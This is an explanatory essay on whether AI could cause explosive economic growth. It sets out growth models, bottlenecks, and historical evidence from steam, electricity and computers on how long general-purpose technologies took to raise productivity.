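The theory doesn't imply that 2% growth will continue. Steady growth needs a steadily growing number of researchers, but the United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, and the share of people doing research can't rise past 100%. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that this kind of model correctly explains recent growth, and so considers stagnation highly plausible. In other models, growth stays steady only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and a slightly different value makes growth explode or fade away.

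### Machines as a new source of people

Davidson then imagines a company announcing robots that can do anything a human worker can, for less money. Total labour would become human labour plus robot labour. Since people could use output to build more robots, more output would again mean more workers and researchers. This would restore the loop that existed when more output led to more children.

Robots might also strengthen the feedback loop, since factories can build robots much faster than families can raise workers. But just as a growing human population needs more food, a growing robot population would need more electricity, metal and chips, which everything else also uses. The analogy shows that a feedback loop could exist again, but it provides little evidence about how fast the loop would run.

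Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out the conditions for an explosion. In one of their models, capital performs a share *a* of the work in producing goods and a share *b* of the work in research. To follow the loop round once, suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises, people invest some of it, and capital eventually rises by 1/(1 − *a*) %. That increases research effort by *b*/(1 − *a*) %, which supports a further improvement in technology of:

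*b* / [(1 − *a*) × (1 − *φ*)] %

If this is more than 1%, each round is bigger than the one before, and output in the model becomes infinite on a definite date. If it is less than 1%, the rounds shrink and output never becomes infinite.

Whether automation makes growth explode depends heavily on *φ*, which captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A lower *φ* means they get harder to find faster. If *φ* is 0.5, growth explodes even when machines do only half the work in both goods production and research. If *φ* is −2, machines would have to do more than 75% of the work in both.

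Returns to research also diminish faster in some fields than in others. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports a model in which automating only 13% of tasks is enough to cause explosive growth, because returns to research have diminished much less in computer hardware than elsewhere. In that model, automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods.

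### When output depends on capital alone

There is a simpler route to acceleration that doesn't require automated research. If machines do all the work of producing goods, output depends only on technology and capital:

output = *A* × *K*

Economists call this an AK model. Today, extra laptops eventually stop being useful because there is nobody left to use them. In an AK economy each machine comes with its own "worker", so twice as much capital always produces twice as much output. If people save a fixed share of output, then:

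growth rate of capital = saving rate × *A* − depreciation

When labour does not limit production, any further improvement in technology raises the growth rate, not just the level of output. Aghion and colleagues distinguish this from growth that becomes infinite at some date, because here the growth rate keeps rising but stays finite.

Full automation wouldn't necessarily make growth explosive, though. Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with 20% of output invested, 5% of capital wearing out each year and capital worth two and a half years' output, so each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year. With those numbers, the AK equation gives growth of 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. To reach 30% with the same saving rate, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year, more than four times as much. Robots that replaced expensive workers might be that productive,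 but the equation can't show whether they would be.

### Bottlenecks

The formula for partial automation assumes that abundant machine work can make up for scarce human work fairly easily. Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% rise in the relative price of one kind reduces its use relative to the other by only 0.5%. When the elasticity is below 1, no amount of one kind can fully replace the other.

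Suppose an economy needs two equally important groups of tasks, *x* and *y*, with an elasticity of 0.5:

output = 1 / (0.5/*x* + 0.5/*y*)

If both groups start with a productivity of 1, output is 1. Making the first group ten times as productive raises output to 1.82. Making it infinitely productive removes the first fraction, but output only reaches 2.

The doubling assumes that nothing else changes. If half the workers had been doing the first group of tasks and they all moved to the second, *y* would double and output would rise further, to 4, but would still be finite.

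Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the case in which nothing else changes. If tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP become infinitely productive and the elasticity is *σ*, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)). It gives these results:

| Share of GDP made infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the share of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
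| One third (an assumed share for cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

These are one-off changes in the level of output, but a doubling would mean average growth of 7% a year if it took ten years and 26% if it took three. Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise but don't by themselves limit how quickly it gets there.

The evidence suggests that the elasticity has been low. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, citing a review of many studies of capital and labour, while two more recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also note that computing power has become vastly cheaper and more abundant, yet the share of American business income paid to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. That share should have risen if computing could easily replace other inputs.

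In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), Nordhaus found a similar pattern in 89 categories of American consumer spending between 1929 and 2012. People tended to spend a smaller share of their budgets on goods whose prices fell relative to others. He noted that electronics can't replace food. He concluded that a singularity, in the sense of unbounded growth, was not near.

These studies describe machines that could do only some tasks, so they are good evidence that partial automation leads to bottlenecks, but not that human work will always be one of them. If machines can do every essential task, it no longer matters how badly they substitute for people in each one. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines can take over every task, but if 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

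They also tried to estimate how long this would take. Using ChatGPT to judge which tasks American businesses had automated since 1950, they found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs. If AI continues that pattern, growth in their model is only 2.5% in 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060.

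The first calibration is very sensitive to the assumed pace of automation. Halving ChatGPT's estimate of that pace cuts the minimum gap from 3.6 points to 0.1. The calibration's paths for complete and incomplete automation also look the same for about 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would tell us little about whether the last tasks will eventually be automated.

Even complete automation might not remove every bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly and are limited by thermodynamics. They also suggest that discoveries may be running out, which no amount of intelligence could fix.

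However, some limits on research might be specific to humans. Scientists now spend years learning what is already known before they can add to it. An AI that could absorb far more of that knowledge might make some discoveries more easily, which would raise *φ*.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and show that a standard textbook model can produce it. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they argue that it is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet money on this view. They say five assumptions would all have to hold for it to happen.

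One assumption is that automation is fast and reaches the whole economy, but there are reasons to doubt this. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes in a literature review that the evidence on savings from AI comes mostly from fairly easy tasks, and that complex, context-dependent work will be harder to automate.

Much less than full automation might be enough to speed up growth sharply. In simulations described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it does roughly 50–70%. Those results assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use. At that elasticity, making 30% of tasks infinitely productive and moving the displaced workers to the remaining tasks would raise output about 2.5-fold. That equals five years of 20% growth, so growth could be that fast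 but only briefly. *GATE* (2025), the paper behind the simulations, also acknowledges that its model leaves out some obstacles, such as rules that might stop AI from replacing lawyers and judges.

People must also keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated. Fast-growing goods add to GDP growth in proportion to their share of the economy, as cotton and iron did in early industrial Britain. If output of automated goods grows 60% a year and they make up half of spending, they add 30 percentage points to growth. If their prices fall so far that they make up only 5% of spending, they add 3 points.

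Imas thinks spending will move towards services that people value because a human provides them. In *What will be scarce?* he compares this to the shift of American workers from farms to factories and offices. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* adds that AI could automate most of the tasks in a job without replacing the person who does it. Some automated goods also need materials or energy that remain scarce.

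The strongest answer to this objection is that a machine-run economy could spend much of its output on mines, factories and more machines, even if consumers mostly wanted human company. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that once machines do all the work, physical resources would permit rapid growth even with present-day manufacturing methods. It estimates that the American economy would first need several years to shift from services and consumer goods to mining and heavy industry. The analysis shows what an economy could do if people chose to maximise growth, but voters and consumers may not want that.

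Growth also depends on demand, because firms invest only if they expect people to buy enough of what they produce. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes how demand could collapse. If most people lost their incomes while the owners of machines already had all they wanted, firms would cut production, and GDP could fall even as technology improved.

But Imas considers the conditions for such a collapse extreme. Owners can buy more machines, and governments can tax the owners and give the money to people who will spend it. In 1930 Keynes expected his contemporaries' grandchildren to have more than enough, but nearly a century later Nordhaus saw no sign that people were running out of things to want. A milder version of the problem, in which uncertainty about future buyers makes firms invest more cautiously, is more plausible.

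Theories of explosive growth also implicitly assume that AI-driven cyber incidents won't destroy economic value, an assumption Moll and Imas doubt. A single attack, however bad, mainly lowers the level of output rather than its growth rate. To reduce growth from 30% to 23.5%, attacks would have to destroy another 5% of the economy every year, even though defenders would have AI too. Attacks could do more damage indirectly if companies and governments responded by keeping AI out of banks, power grids and hospitals, because that would slow the adoption that explosive growth depends on.

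The remaining assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology grow explosively. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, even a huge increase in research might not do this. The reply is that faster invention may not be necessary, since an economy run entirely by machines could grow by building more of them. But at today's average output per dollar of capital, that gives growth of only about 3% a year. Explosive growth without faster invention would require a machine economy to produce much more per dollar of capital than today's economy, whose capital includes houses, roads and offices.

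A list of five requirements can make an outcome look less likely than it is, because the requirements may be related. Here they are, since AI that could do most jobs would probably also be good at research and at defending computer networks. If each requirement had an even chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 3% if they were unrelated, and higher if they were linked in this way. Moll and Imas's case is strongest on the first two, because old institutions and human preferences could hold growth back for years however capable the machines became.

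### What the newest models depend on

Theoretical work since 2025 has looked more closely at research, particularly research on AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress in efficiency, which is how much AI work a given amount of computing can do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Better efficiency works like population growth among AI researchers. In the model, both efficiency and capability have to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

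With unlimited computing but some tasks still reserved for people, the most research that the economy can do is:

human researchers / (share of tasks only humans can do)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

Automating some research tasks lets researchers move to the tasks that remain. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *σ*, is 0.5 and people are needed for 10% of tasks, total research can be 100 times what the humans could do alone. If they are needed for 1%, it can be 10,000 times. If *σ* is 0.3, the multiple for 10% falls from 100 to about 27.

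Suppose technology was growing 1% a year, *φ* was −2, and research effort did rise a hundredfold and then stayed there. If a hundred times the effort produced a hundred times as many ideas, technology would double in a little over two years. By then its growth rate would have fallen to an eighth of what it was just after the increase in effort, and once technology had improved about 4.6-fold, growth would be back at 1% a year. Research effort would have to keep multiplying for growth to stay explosive.

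Experiments also need computing power, which could be the scarce input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily researchers can substitute for computing power in AI research, using data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline version of the model, they substitute quite easily. When the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution falls to about zero. In that version, even an enormous supply of AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. The data are too limited to settle which version is right.

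A low elasticity of substitution between tasks holds back output while people are still needed for some of them, but it might also speed up the automation of those tasks, provided that machines can learn them at all. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at a task as they collect data from doing it. When tasks can't easily replace one another, firms have a strong reason to put capital into the ones where machines lag, which generates the missing data, and automation continues until it is complete. When tasks are easy to substitute, capital may concentrate in the few that machines already do well, and automation can stall.

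## How long steam, electricity and computers took to raise productivity

Moll and Imas think old institutions could hold back AI for years, however capable it becomes. Steam power, electricity and computers offer some evidence on this, because each took decades to have its largest effect on productivity. Economists call them general-purpose technologies, meaning they keep improving after their invention, spread across most of the economy and prompt further inventions.

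The category of general purpose technologies is loose. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that other economists have included waterwheels, lasers and mass production, but doubt that history has been long enough for so many revolutions. Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples partly because they turned out to matter so much, so we can learn little from them about how often promising technologies disappoint.

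### Isolating one technology

To isolate one technology, economists extend ordinary growth accounting by separating its equipment from other capital, and the productivity gains of the industry that supplies it from other gains:

contribution to growth in output per worker = equipment's share of national income × growth of equipment per worker + supplying industry's sales as a share of GDP × its TFP growth

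British railways added 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1850 and 1870. Railway capital per worker grew 5.9% a year, which contributed 0.12 points when weighted by railway profits, at 2.1% of GDP. The railways' total factor productivity grew 3.5% a year, which contributed the other 0.14 points when weighted by railway sales, at 4.0% of GDP.

The formula shows why a new technology does little for growth at first. Steam horsepower per worker grew 4.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, slightly faster than the 3.9% a year between 1870 and 1910. But income from steam engines was only 0.1% of national income in the earlier period, compared with 2.2% in the later one. Adding engines therefore added 0.004 percentage points a year to growth before 1800 and 0.09 points after 1870.

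Railways also show why a technology's effect on growth fades. After 1870 railway sales rose to 6% of GDP, but Britain had already built most of its main lines. Railway capital per worker therefore grew only 0.4% a year, and the contribution to growth fell to 0.07 percentage points. Trains remained as useful as before but no longer raised output much further.

The method assumes that equipment is worth what it earns, so it counts computers as contributing even if the firm that bought them never used them. It misses what users gain by reorganising their work, unless researchers estimate these "spillovers" separately. It also leaves out what investors would otherwise have done with their money. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that they would have earned a normal return elsewhere, so he counted only the TFP part.

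### Steam

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied this method to Britain:

| Percentage points a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | negligible | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | negligible | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

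Steam contributed almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830, and its effect peaked about a century after Watt's patent of 1769. Britain had only 165,000 horsepower of steam in 1830, compared with about 2 million in 1870. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's engine, national income in 1800 would have been 0.1% lower. Even at its peak, steam accounted for a little over a third of the growth in output per worker, which averaged just over 1% a year between 1831 and 1873.

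Early steam engines wasted a lot of coal. Newcomen's engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. In a typical Manchester cotton mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £13.4 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

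High-pressure steam was decades old by 1850. Engineers in Cornwall had used it in tin mines early in the century because coal was very expensive there. Mill owners in Lancashire had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so the Cornish engines weren't worth their higher price. The Lancashire boiler of the early 1840s made high-pressure steam profitable in textile mills, and after 1850 advances in the theory of heat explained why it worked.

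Steam was even slower to spread in shipping. Early steamships burned so much coal that carrying it left too little room for cargo. In 1870 a steamship could make money only on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles, but by the 1890s steamships could run profitably from Britain to the Far East.

Much of steam's long delay was therefore the time it took to invent a good steam engine. Railways had their largest effect only 20 to 40 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830. The date of steam's overall peak also depends on railways, since the contribution of stationary engines was still rising after 1870.

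Crafts's totals leave out spillovers. An earlier paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001), makes the extreme assumption that steam caused all TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860. This adds 0.22 points a year, which is certainly too much, because inventors developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Spillovers are more plausible after 1850, when better engines gave factories steadier power and made it easier for them to cluster in cities. Including these spillovers would probably make the late peak more pronounced.

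### Electricity

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used electricity to explain why computers had not yet transformed productivity. According to the history site HNN's account of his argument, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. David argued that factories had to be redesigned before they could benefit much from electricity.

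Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the factory ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

American manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machines in 1883. At first they usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor drove 1,200 looms this way in a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut. From the 1890s, some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The last step, giving every machine its own motor ("unit drive"), did not become the usual arrangement until after the First World War.

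Unit drive saved energy, but the bigger gains came from changing the factory. Firms could arrange machines in the order the work moved between them. With no shafts overhead, they could install cranes and better lighting and use lighter, single-storey buildings. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor space.

| Year | Electric motors' share of American factory power |
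|---|---|
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1909 | just under 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Productivity surged only after electricity supplied about half of factory power. Based on figures Devine reproduces, output per hour in manufacturing rose 12% between 1909 and 1919 and 72% between 1919 and 1929. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew more than 5% a year in the 1920s. The improvement was unusually broad, with growth speeding up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

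David and Wright attribute the delay largely to factory owners having little reason to tear down steam-powered plants that still worked. Unit drive therefore spread mainly when firms built new plants, as many did in the 1920s. Cheap power also came late. In 1909 factories generated most of the electricity for their own motors, but by 1919 they bought most of it from utilities, whose large power stations had become much more efficient. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines they had built to be driven by belts.

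The labor market also changed in the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, rose to 50–70% above their level of a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much of the productivity surge was due to electric motors.

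Britain had the same technology, but its manufacturing productivity grew more slowly than America's. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) reports that manufacturing TFP grew by 1.9% a year in Britain between 1924 and 1937, compared with 3.8% in the United States between 1919 and 1941. The periods and economic conditions differ, but evidently the arrival of electric motors did not guarantee growth at the American rate.

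Estimates of electricity's effect on the whole American economy vary a lot. In a 2001 paper, Crafts compared industries and estimated that unit drive added 2.4 points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so that is roughly 0.7 points nationally, and his total for electricity was 0.98. Crafts and Woltjer's later total is only 0.37, mostly because they estimate much smaller spillovers. Both totals are imprecise, and neither includes gains from reorganising offices.

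### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But computers were already contributing a lot by then. Crafts's 2004 paper reproduces estimates for American businesses, in which information and communications technology (ICT) includes computers, software and telecoms equipment:

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | Points from ICT |
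|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

Information and communications technology (ICT) accounted for half of productivity growth even before 1990. Solow's joke that you could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics seemed true because the rest of the economy was contributing so little. In the late 1990s, growth in output per hour rose by 0.89 percentage points and ICT's contribution rose by 0.92, enough to account for the entire acceleration. Crafts suggested that the real paradox was that economists had expected so much of computers so soon.

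The surge did not last. Crafts and Woltjer, who use newer estimates, put the ICT contribution at 0.77 percentage points a year for 1974–1995, 1.50 for 1995–2004 and 0.64 for 2004–2012. People used computers far more in 2012 than in 1995 but, as with the railways, a technology has to keep spreading or improving quickly to keep adding to growth.

Computers had a large effect early on because their prices fell so fast. Between 1974 and 1995, the quality-adjusted price of computing equipment fell about 22% a year. At that rate it drops by 80% in six and a half years, while the yearly cost of steam power in the Manchester mill took 110 years to fall that much.

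ICT's measured contribution is larger than steam's partly because ICT prices are adjusted for quality, while steam has no comparable price index. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to ICT's contribution. Without it, ICT would have contributed about 0.5 points a year between 1974 and 1990, still more than steam ever did.

GDP also leaves out some of what people gain from new products. *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* (Crafts, 2003) cites an estimate that mobile phones were worth $111 billion more to American consumers in 1999 than they paid for them. That was a little over 1% of American GDP.

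### Have the delays become shorter?

| Technology | Starting date | Contribution before the peak (points a year) | Peak period | Years from start to peak | Contribution at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | Watt's patent, 1769 | 0.20 (1830–1850) | 1850–1870 | 81–101 | 0.41 |
| Electricity (United States) | First sales of electric power, 1882 | 0.10 (1899–1919) | 1919–1929 | 37–47 | 0.37 |
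| Computers (United States) | Microchip, 1959 | 0.77 (1974–1995) | 1995–2004 | 36–45 | 1.50 |

(The steam figures are from Crafts's 2004 paper, and the others are from Crafts and Woltjer.)

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concludes that there was a substantial lag before steam and electricity raised productivity, but not before computers did. This is true if the lag is measured from invention to the first noticeable effect. Computers contributed more to productivity growth in an average year between 1974 and 1995 than steam or electricity did at their peaks, unless the older, higher estimate for electricity is right. But computers took about as long as electricity to go from invention to their peak contribution.

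The starting dates are also debatable. Steam took about 150 years to peak if we count from Newcomen's engine of 1712, and computers took 24 to 33 years if we count from the microprocessor of 1971 instead of the microchip. With only three cases and such flexible dates, we can't work out a trend and extend it to AI.

Fogel's stricter test, which counts only TFP, changes the ranking but not the general picture. It gives peak contributions of 0.21 points for steam, 0.30 for electricity and 0.72 for computers.

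These percentages can compound into a large change in output. Steam raised British output per worker by about 28% in the 80 years from 1830 to 1910, and ICT raised American output per hour by about 41% in the 38 years from 1974 to 2012.

The causes of these delays are more useful for thinking about AI than their average length. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarises Crafts's 2021 study, lists gradual improvements to the technology, slowly falling equipment prices and the time firms need to reorganise as causes. Steam was delayed mostly by the engine and its cost. Devine notes that replacing water power with steam required far less redesign than switching to electricity did. Electric motors worked well long before most factories could make full use of them. Computers got cheaper so quickly that they affected productivity early,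 though studies of individual firms found that some gains came only after the firms had reorganised.

### Will AI do more than the computer did?

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that we would be lucky if AI raised productivity even as much as computers did. Computers, he says, made it faster to calculate and to find information, and people could mostly trust the results. A spreadsheet would add numbers up correctly, even if someone had typed one of them in wrong. But AI writes text and code that can look right when it is wrong, so someone with expertise has to check it. Frey calls this need for checking the "verification tax".

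Suppose a lawyer needs eight hours to draft a document and two to check it. An AI model drafts it in minutes, but the lawyer needs six hours to check every citation and test the argument. The job takes six hours instead of ten, so output per hour rises by two thirds, but there would be no gain if checking took ten hours.

Frey supports this with two studies. An AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% in customer support, where the work was standardised and easy to check. But experienced software developers took about 19% longer when they could use AI on their own projects. He also cites Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, which in spring 2026 had to answer for a court filing full of invented citations, which the opposing lawyers had found. Frey adds that errors will matter more as AI agents start to move money and change code by themselves, and that firms that hire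 fewer junior staff may eventually run out of people able to check the work.

The software study is weak evidence about AI today, because it tested tools from early 2025 and coding agents have improved a lot since. Checking also takes people less time when a computer can do it, for example by running tests on a program or verifying a formal proof. Managers don't redo all of a reliable employee's work, and they may come to treat reliable AI the same way. The extra work of checking is likely to last longest where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, or where the law requires a person to take responsibility. A federal judge in Texas already requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any text drafted by AI.

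Frey also makes the computer revolution sound easier than it was. Computers did more than replace a trip to the library with a web search, and firms had to reorganise to get some of the benefits. If AI also requires reorganisation, that is a reason to expect a delayed effect, but not a smaller one.

People can use AI on phones and computers they already own, whereas electricity needed new wiring, new machines and often a new building. Steam took about 60 years after Watt's patent to match water power in Britain, and electricity took more than 35 years to supply half of American factory power. AI is already a routine tool in many offices, though ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

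But the number of people using AI can be a misleading guide to its effect on productivity. Electric motors supplied half of factory power in 1919, but most of the gains came later because many motors were still turning shafts. An employee who asks a chatbot to draft the same weekly report as before is using AI in much the same way. The number of firms that have changed what they do and who does it would be more informative, but these firms are hard to count. Nobody kept comprehensive records of unit drive either, so Devine had to infer its spread from engineers' debates, machine designs and the growth of utilities.

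AI is also improving much faster than steam engines did, and fast growth in the use of a technology can make up for its small share of the economy. If AI equipment earned 3% of national income, the amount of it per worker would have to grow 50% a year to add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, as computers did at their peak. This ignores any productivity gains in making the equipment. Steam power never grew nearly that fast, but the stock of computer hardware grew 36% a year in the late 1990s.

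AI could do some of the reorganising itself. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and provide free engineering help, because firms didn't automatically become more productive when they switched to electricity. An AI agent might supply this kind of expertise along with the technology, by working out how a firm operates, rewriting its software and training its staff. That could remove much of the delay caused by people not knowing how to use a new tool.

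It would do less to shorten the delays that came from people having no reason to change. Factory owners kept their old plants because the plants still made money, and a firm with profitable software, long contracts and a cautious legal department may be just as slow to change. Frey thinks that regulators, insurers, courts and professions will need years to agree on how to check AI's work and who is liable for its mistakes. AI can draft the new rules quickly, but people still have to accept them. New firms built around AI from the start could avoid some of these obstacles, just as new factories were the easiest places to install unit drive.

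AI may also differ from the computer in how much it helps research. The IMF (2025) describes AI as both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. Crafts thought that inventing a new way to invent was the essence of the first Industrial Revolution, and that AI might do something similar by making research more productive. Much of the benefit would then appear as TFP growth in medicine, energy or manufacturing, and growth accounting that covered only AI equipment and the companies that make it would leave out that benefit.

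## Whether the British acceleration is a precedent for a larger one

Forecasts that AI will push growth above 20% a year strike many people as absurd, because no leading economy has ever sustained anything close to that. A common reply is that people in the 1700s would have wrongly dismissed the growth of the next century as absurd too. British output per person grew about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652. Growth then rose to about 1.02% a year by 1850 and stayed there until 1913. If growth could rise fifteenfold once, the argument goes, we shouldn't rule out a further tenfold rise, from 2% a year to 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the same comparison in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* when they ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster.

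The historian E. A. Wrigley, writing for VoxEU, notes that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo firmly dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth while it was starting around them. They had a good reason, since land was limited and nearly everything people made depended on it. Their theory of why growth had to stay slow was sensible but wrong, which should make us less confident in similar theories today, though we can't infer from it how fast growth could become.

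### Clancy's test

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, the economist Matt Clancy (2026) accepts these growth rates but thinks the comparison is misleading. Ten times the early British average is only 0.7% a year, and single years of growth that fast were fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began. Ten times the modern average is about 20%, and years of growth that fast are much rarer.

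To allow for this, he compares the British acceleration with the standard deviation of yearly growth, which measures how far growth typically strays from its average. The calculation has two steps:

size of the British acceleration = (1.02 − 0.07) / early standard deviation

equivalent growth today = today's average + size of the British acceleration × today's standard deviation

Clancy estimates that an acceleration like Britain's would raise growth in frontier economies to about 2.8% a year. Illustrative numbers reproduce this result. Suppose the standard deviation of growth was 5 percentage points in early Britain and is 4.2 points today, and that frontier growth averages 2%. The British acceleration of 0.95 percentage points was then 0.95 / 5 = 0.19 standard deviations, and an acceleration of the same relative size today would bring growth to 2 + 0.19 × 4.2 = 2.8%.

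The same numbers show why fast years were once so common. If yearly growth followed a bell curve, it would have exceeded 0.7% in about 45% of early years, while today it would reach 20% about once in 100,000 years.

Growth of 2.8% would still matter a great deal, because over a century it would multiply income about sixteenfold, compared with sevenfold at 2%. But income would take 25 years to double, while at 20% it would take less than four.

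### Ratios, percentage points and standard deviations

The answer depends mostly on how we compare the two periods:

| Comparison | British change | Same change starting from 2% | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, 1252–1652 to 1850–1913 | 14.6 times | 29% | 2.7 |
| Ratio, 1086–1700 to 1700–1870 | 3.7 times | 7.4% | 9.7 |
| Percentage points, 1252–1652 to 1850–1913 | 0.95 points | 2.95% | 24 |
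| Clancy's standard deviations | 0.95 points, relative to yearly variation | 2.8% | 25 |

The second row uses Broadberry's averages of 0.13% a year for 1086–1700 and 0.48% for 1700–1870. The later average includes the slow decades before 1830, so it understates how fast Britain eventually grew. But the fifteenfold figure is no more natural a measure, since it compares growth before and after the transition and leaves out the two centuries in between.

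The ratio of later to earlier growth is also very sensitive to errors when the earlier rate is close to zero. Growth of 0.07% a year for 400 years raises income by about 32%. If income in 1252 was 20% lower than historians estimate, early growth was 0.13% a year and the acceleration was eightfold, whereas if it was 20% higher, early growth was 0.02% a year and the acceleration was more than fortyfold. Errors of that size are quite possible in reconstructions of medieval output.

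Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, estimate that trend growth per person was zero before the 1660s, then sped up once before the Industrial Revolution and again after it. Because the starting rate is zero, the ratio of later growth to earlier growth can't be calculated. Graves (2025), in *Industrial Revolution began in 1689 or 1649?*, sees a similar pattern in the Maddison data, where British income per person rose until about 1390 and then stayed mostly flat until 1649. If so, the 0.07% average combines the gains around the time of the Black Death with more than two centuries of almost no growth.

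Percentage points are much more stable. Lowering early growth from 0.07% to zero changes the British acceleration only from 0.95 points to 1.02. They are also the natural unit if a new technology adds to existing growth, as steam and computers do in growth accounting. But in percentage points, a rise from 0.07% to 1.02% counts the same as one from 2% to 2.95%. The first cut the time income takes to double from about 990 years to 68, while the second would cut it from 35 years to 24.

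Comparing growth rates by ratio makes more sense if growth feeds on itself, as in the accelerating models of world output. Someone who believes AI would restore the loop between output and ideas therefore has a reason to think in ratios, but that reason comes from the theory. We can't determine from the British figures alone whether to multiply the growth rate or add to it.

Standard deviations are a good way to measure how surprising a growth rate would be, but less good for measuring what a technology could do. If better economic policy reduced the standard deviation of modern growth from 4.2 points to 2.1, Clancy's method would put the equivalent of the Industrial Revolution at 2.4% instead of 2.8%, even though nothing about AI had changed.

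### Bad harvests and bad data

Early growth varied a lot partly because harvests did. In the yearly figures that Graves lists, French output per person fell 13%, from $2,007 in 1362 to $1,751 in 1363. Two years later it was back to $1,946. We don't know how much of this swing was real and how much comes from errors in the data.

Year-to-year errors in the data make early growth look more variable than it was, and so make the British acceleration look smaller in standard deviations. Correcting them would raise Clancy's 2.8%. With the illustrative numbers above, if half of the early variance was error, the true standard deviation was about 3.5 points and the modern equivalent is 3.1%. If three quarters was error, the modern equivalent is 3.6%. For the modern equivalent to reach 20%, the early standard deviation would have to fall from 5 points to about 0.2, which is implausibly low for a country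 that depended on its harvests.

Some errors work in the other direction. Where historians lacked yearly evidence and assumed smooth growth, the figures omit real ups and downs. Measurement error is therefore a reason to doubt the precision of Clancy's result, but the tenfold claim still fails by his measure.

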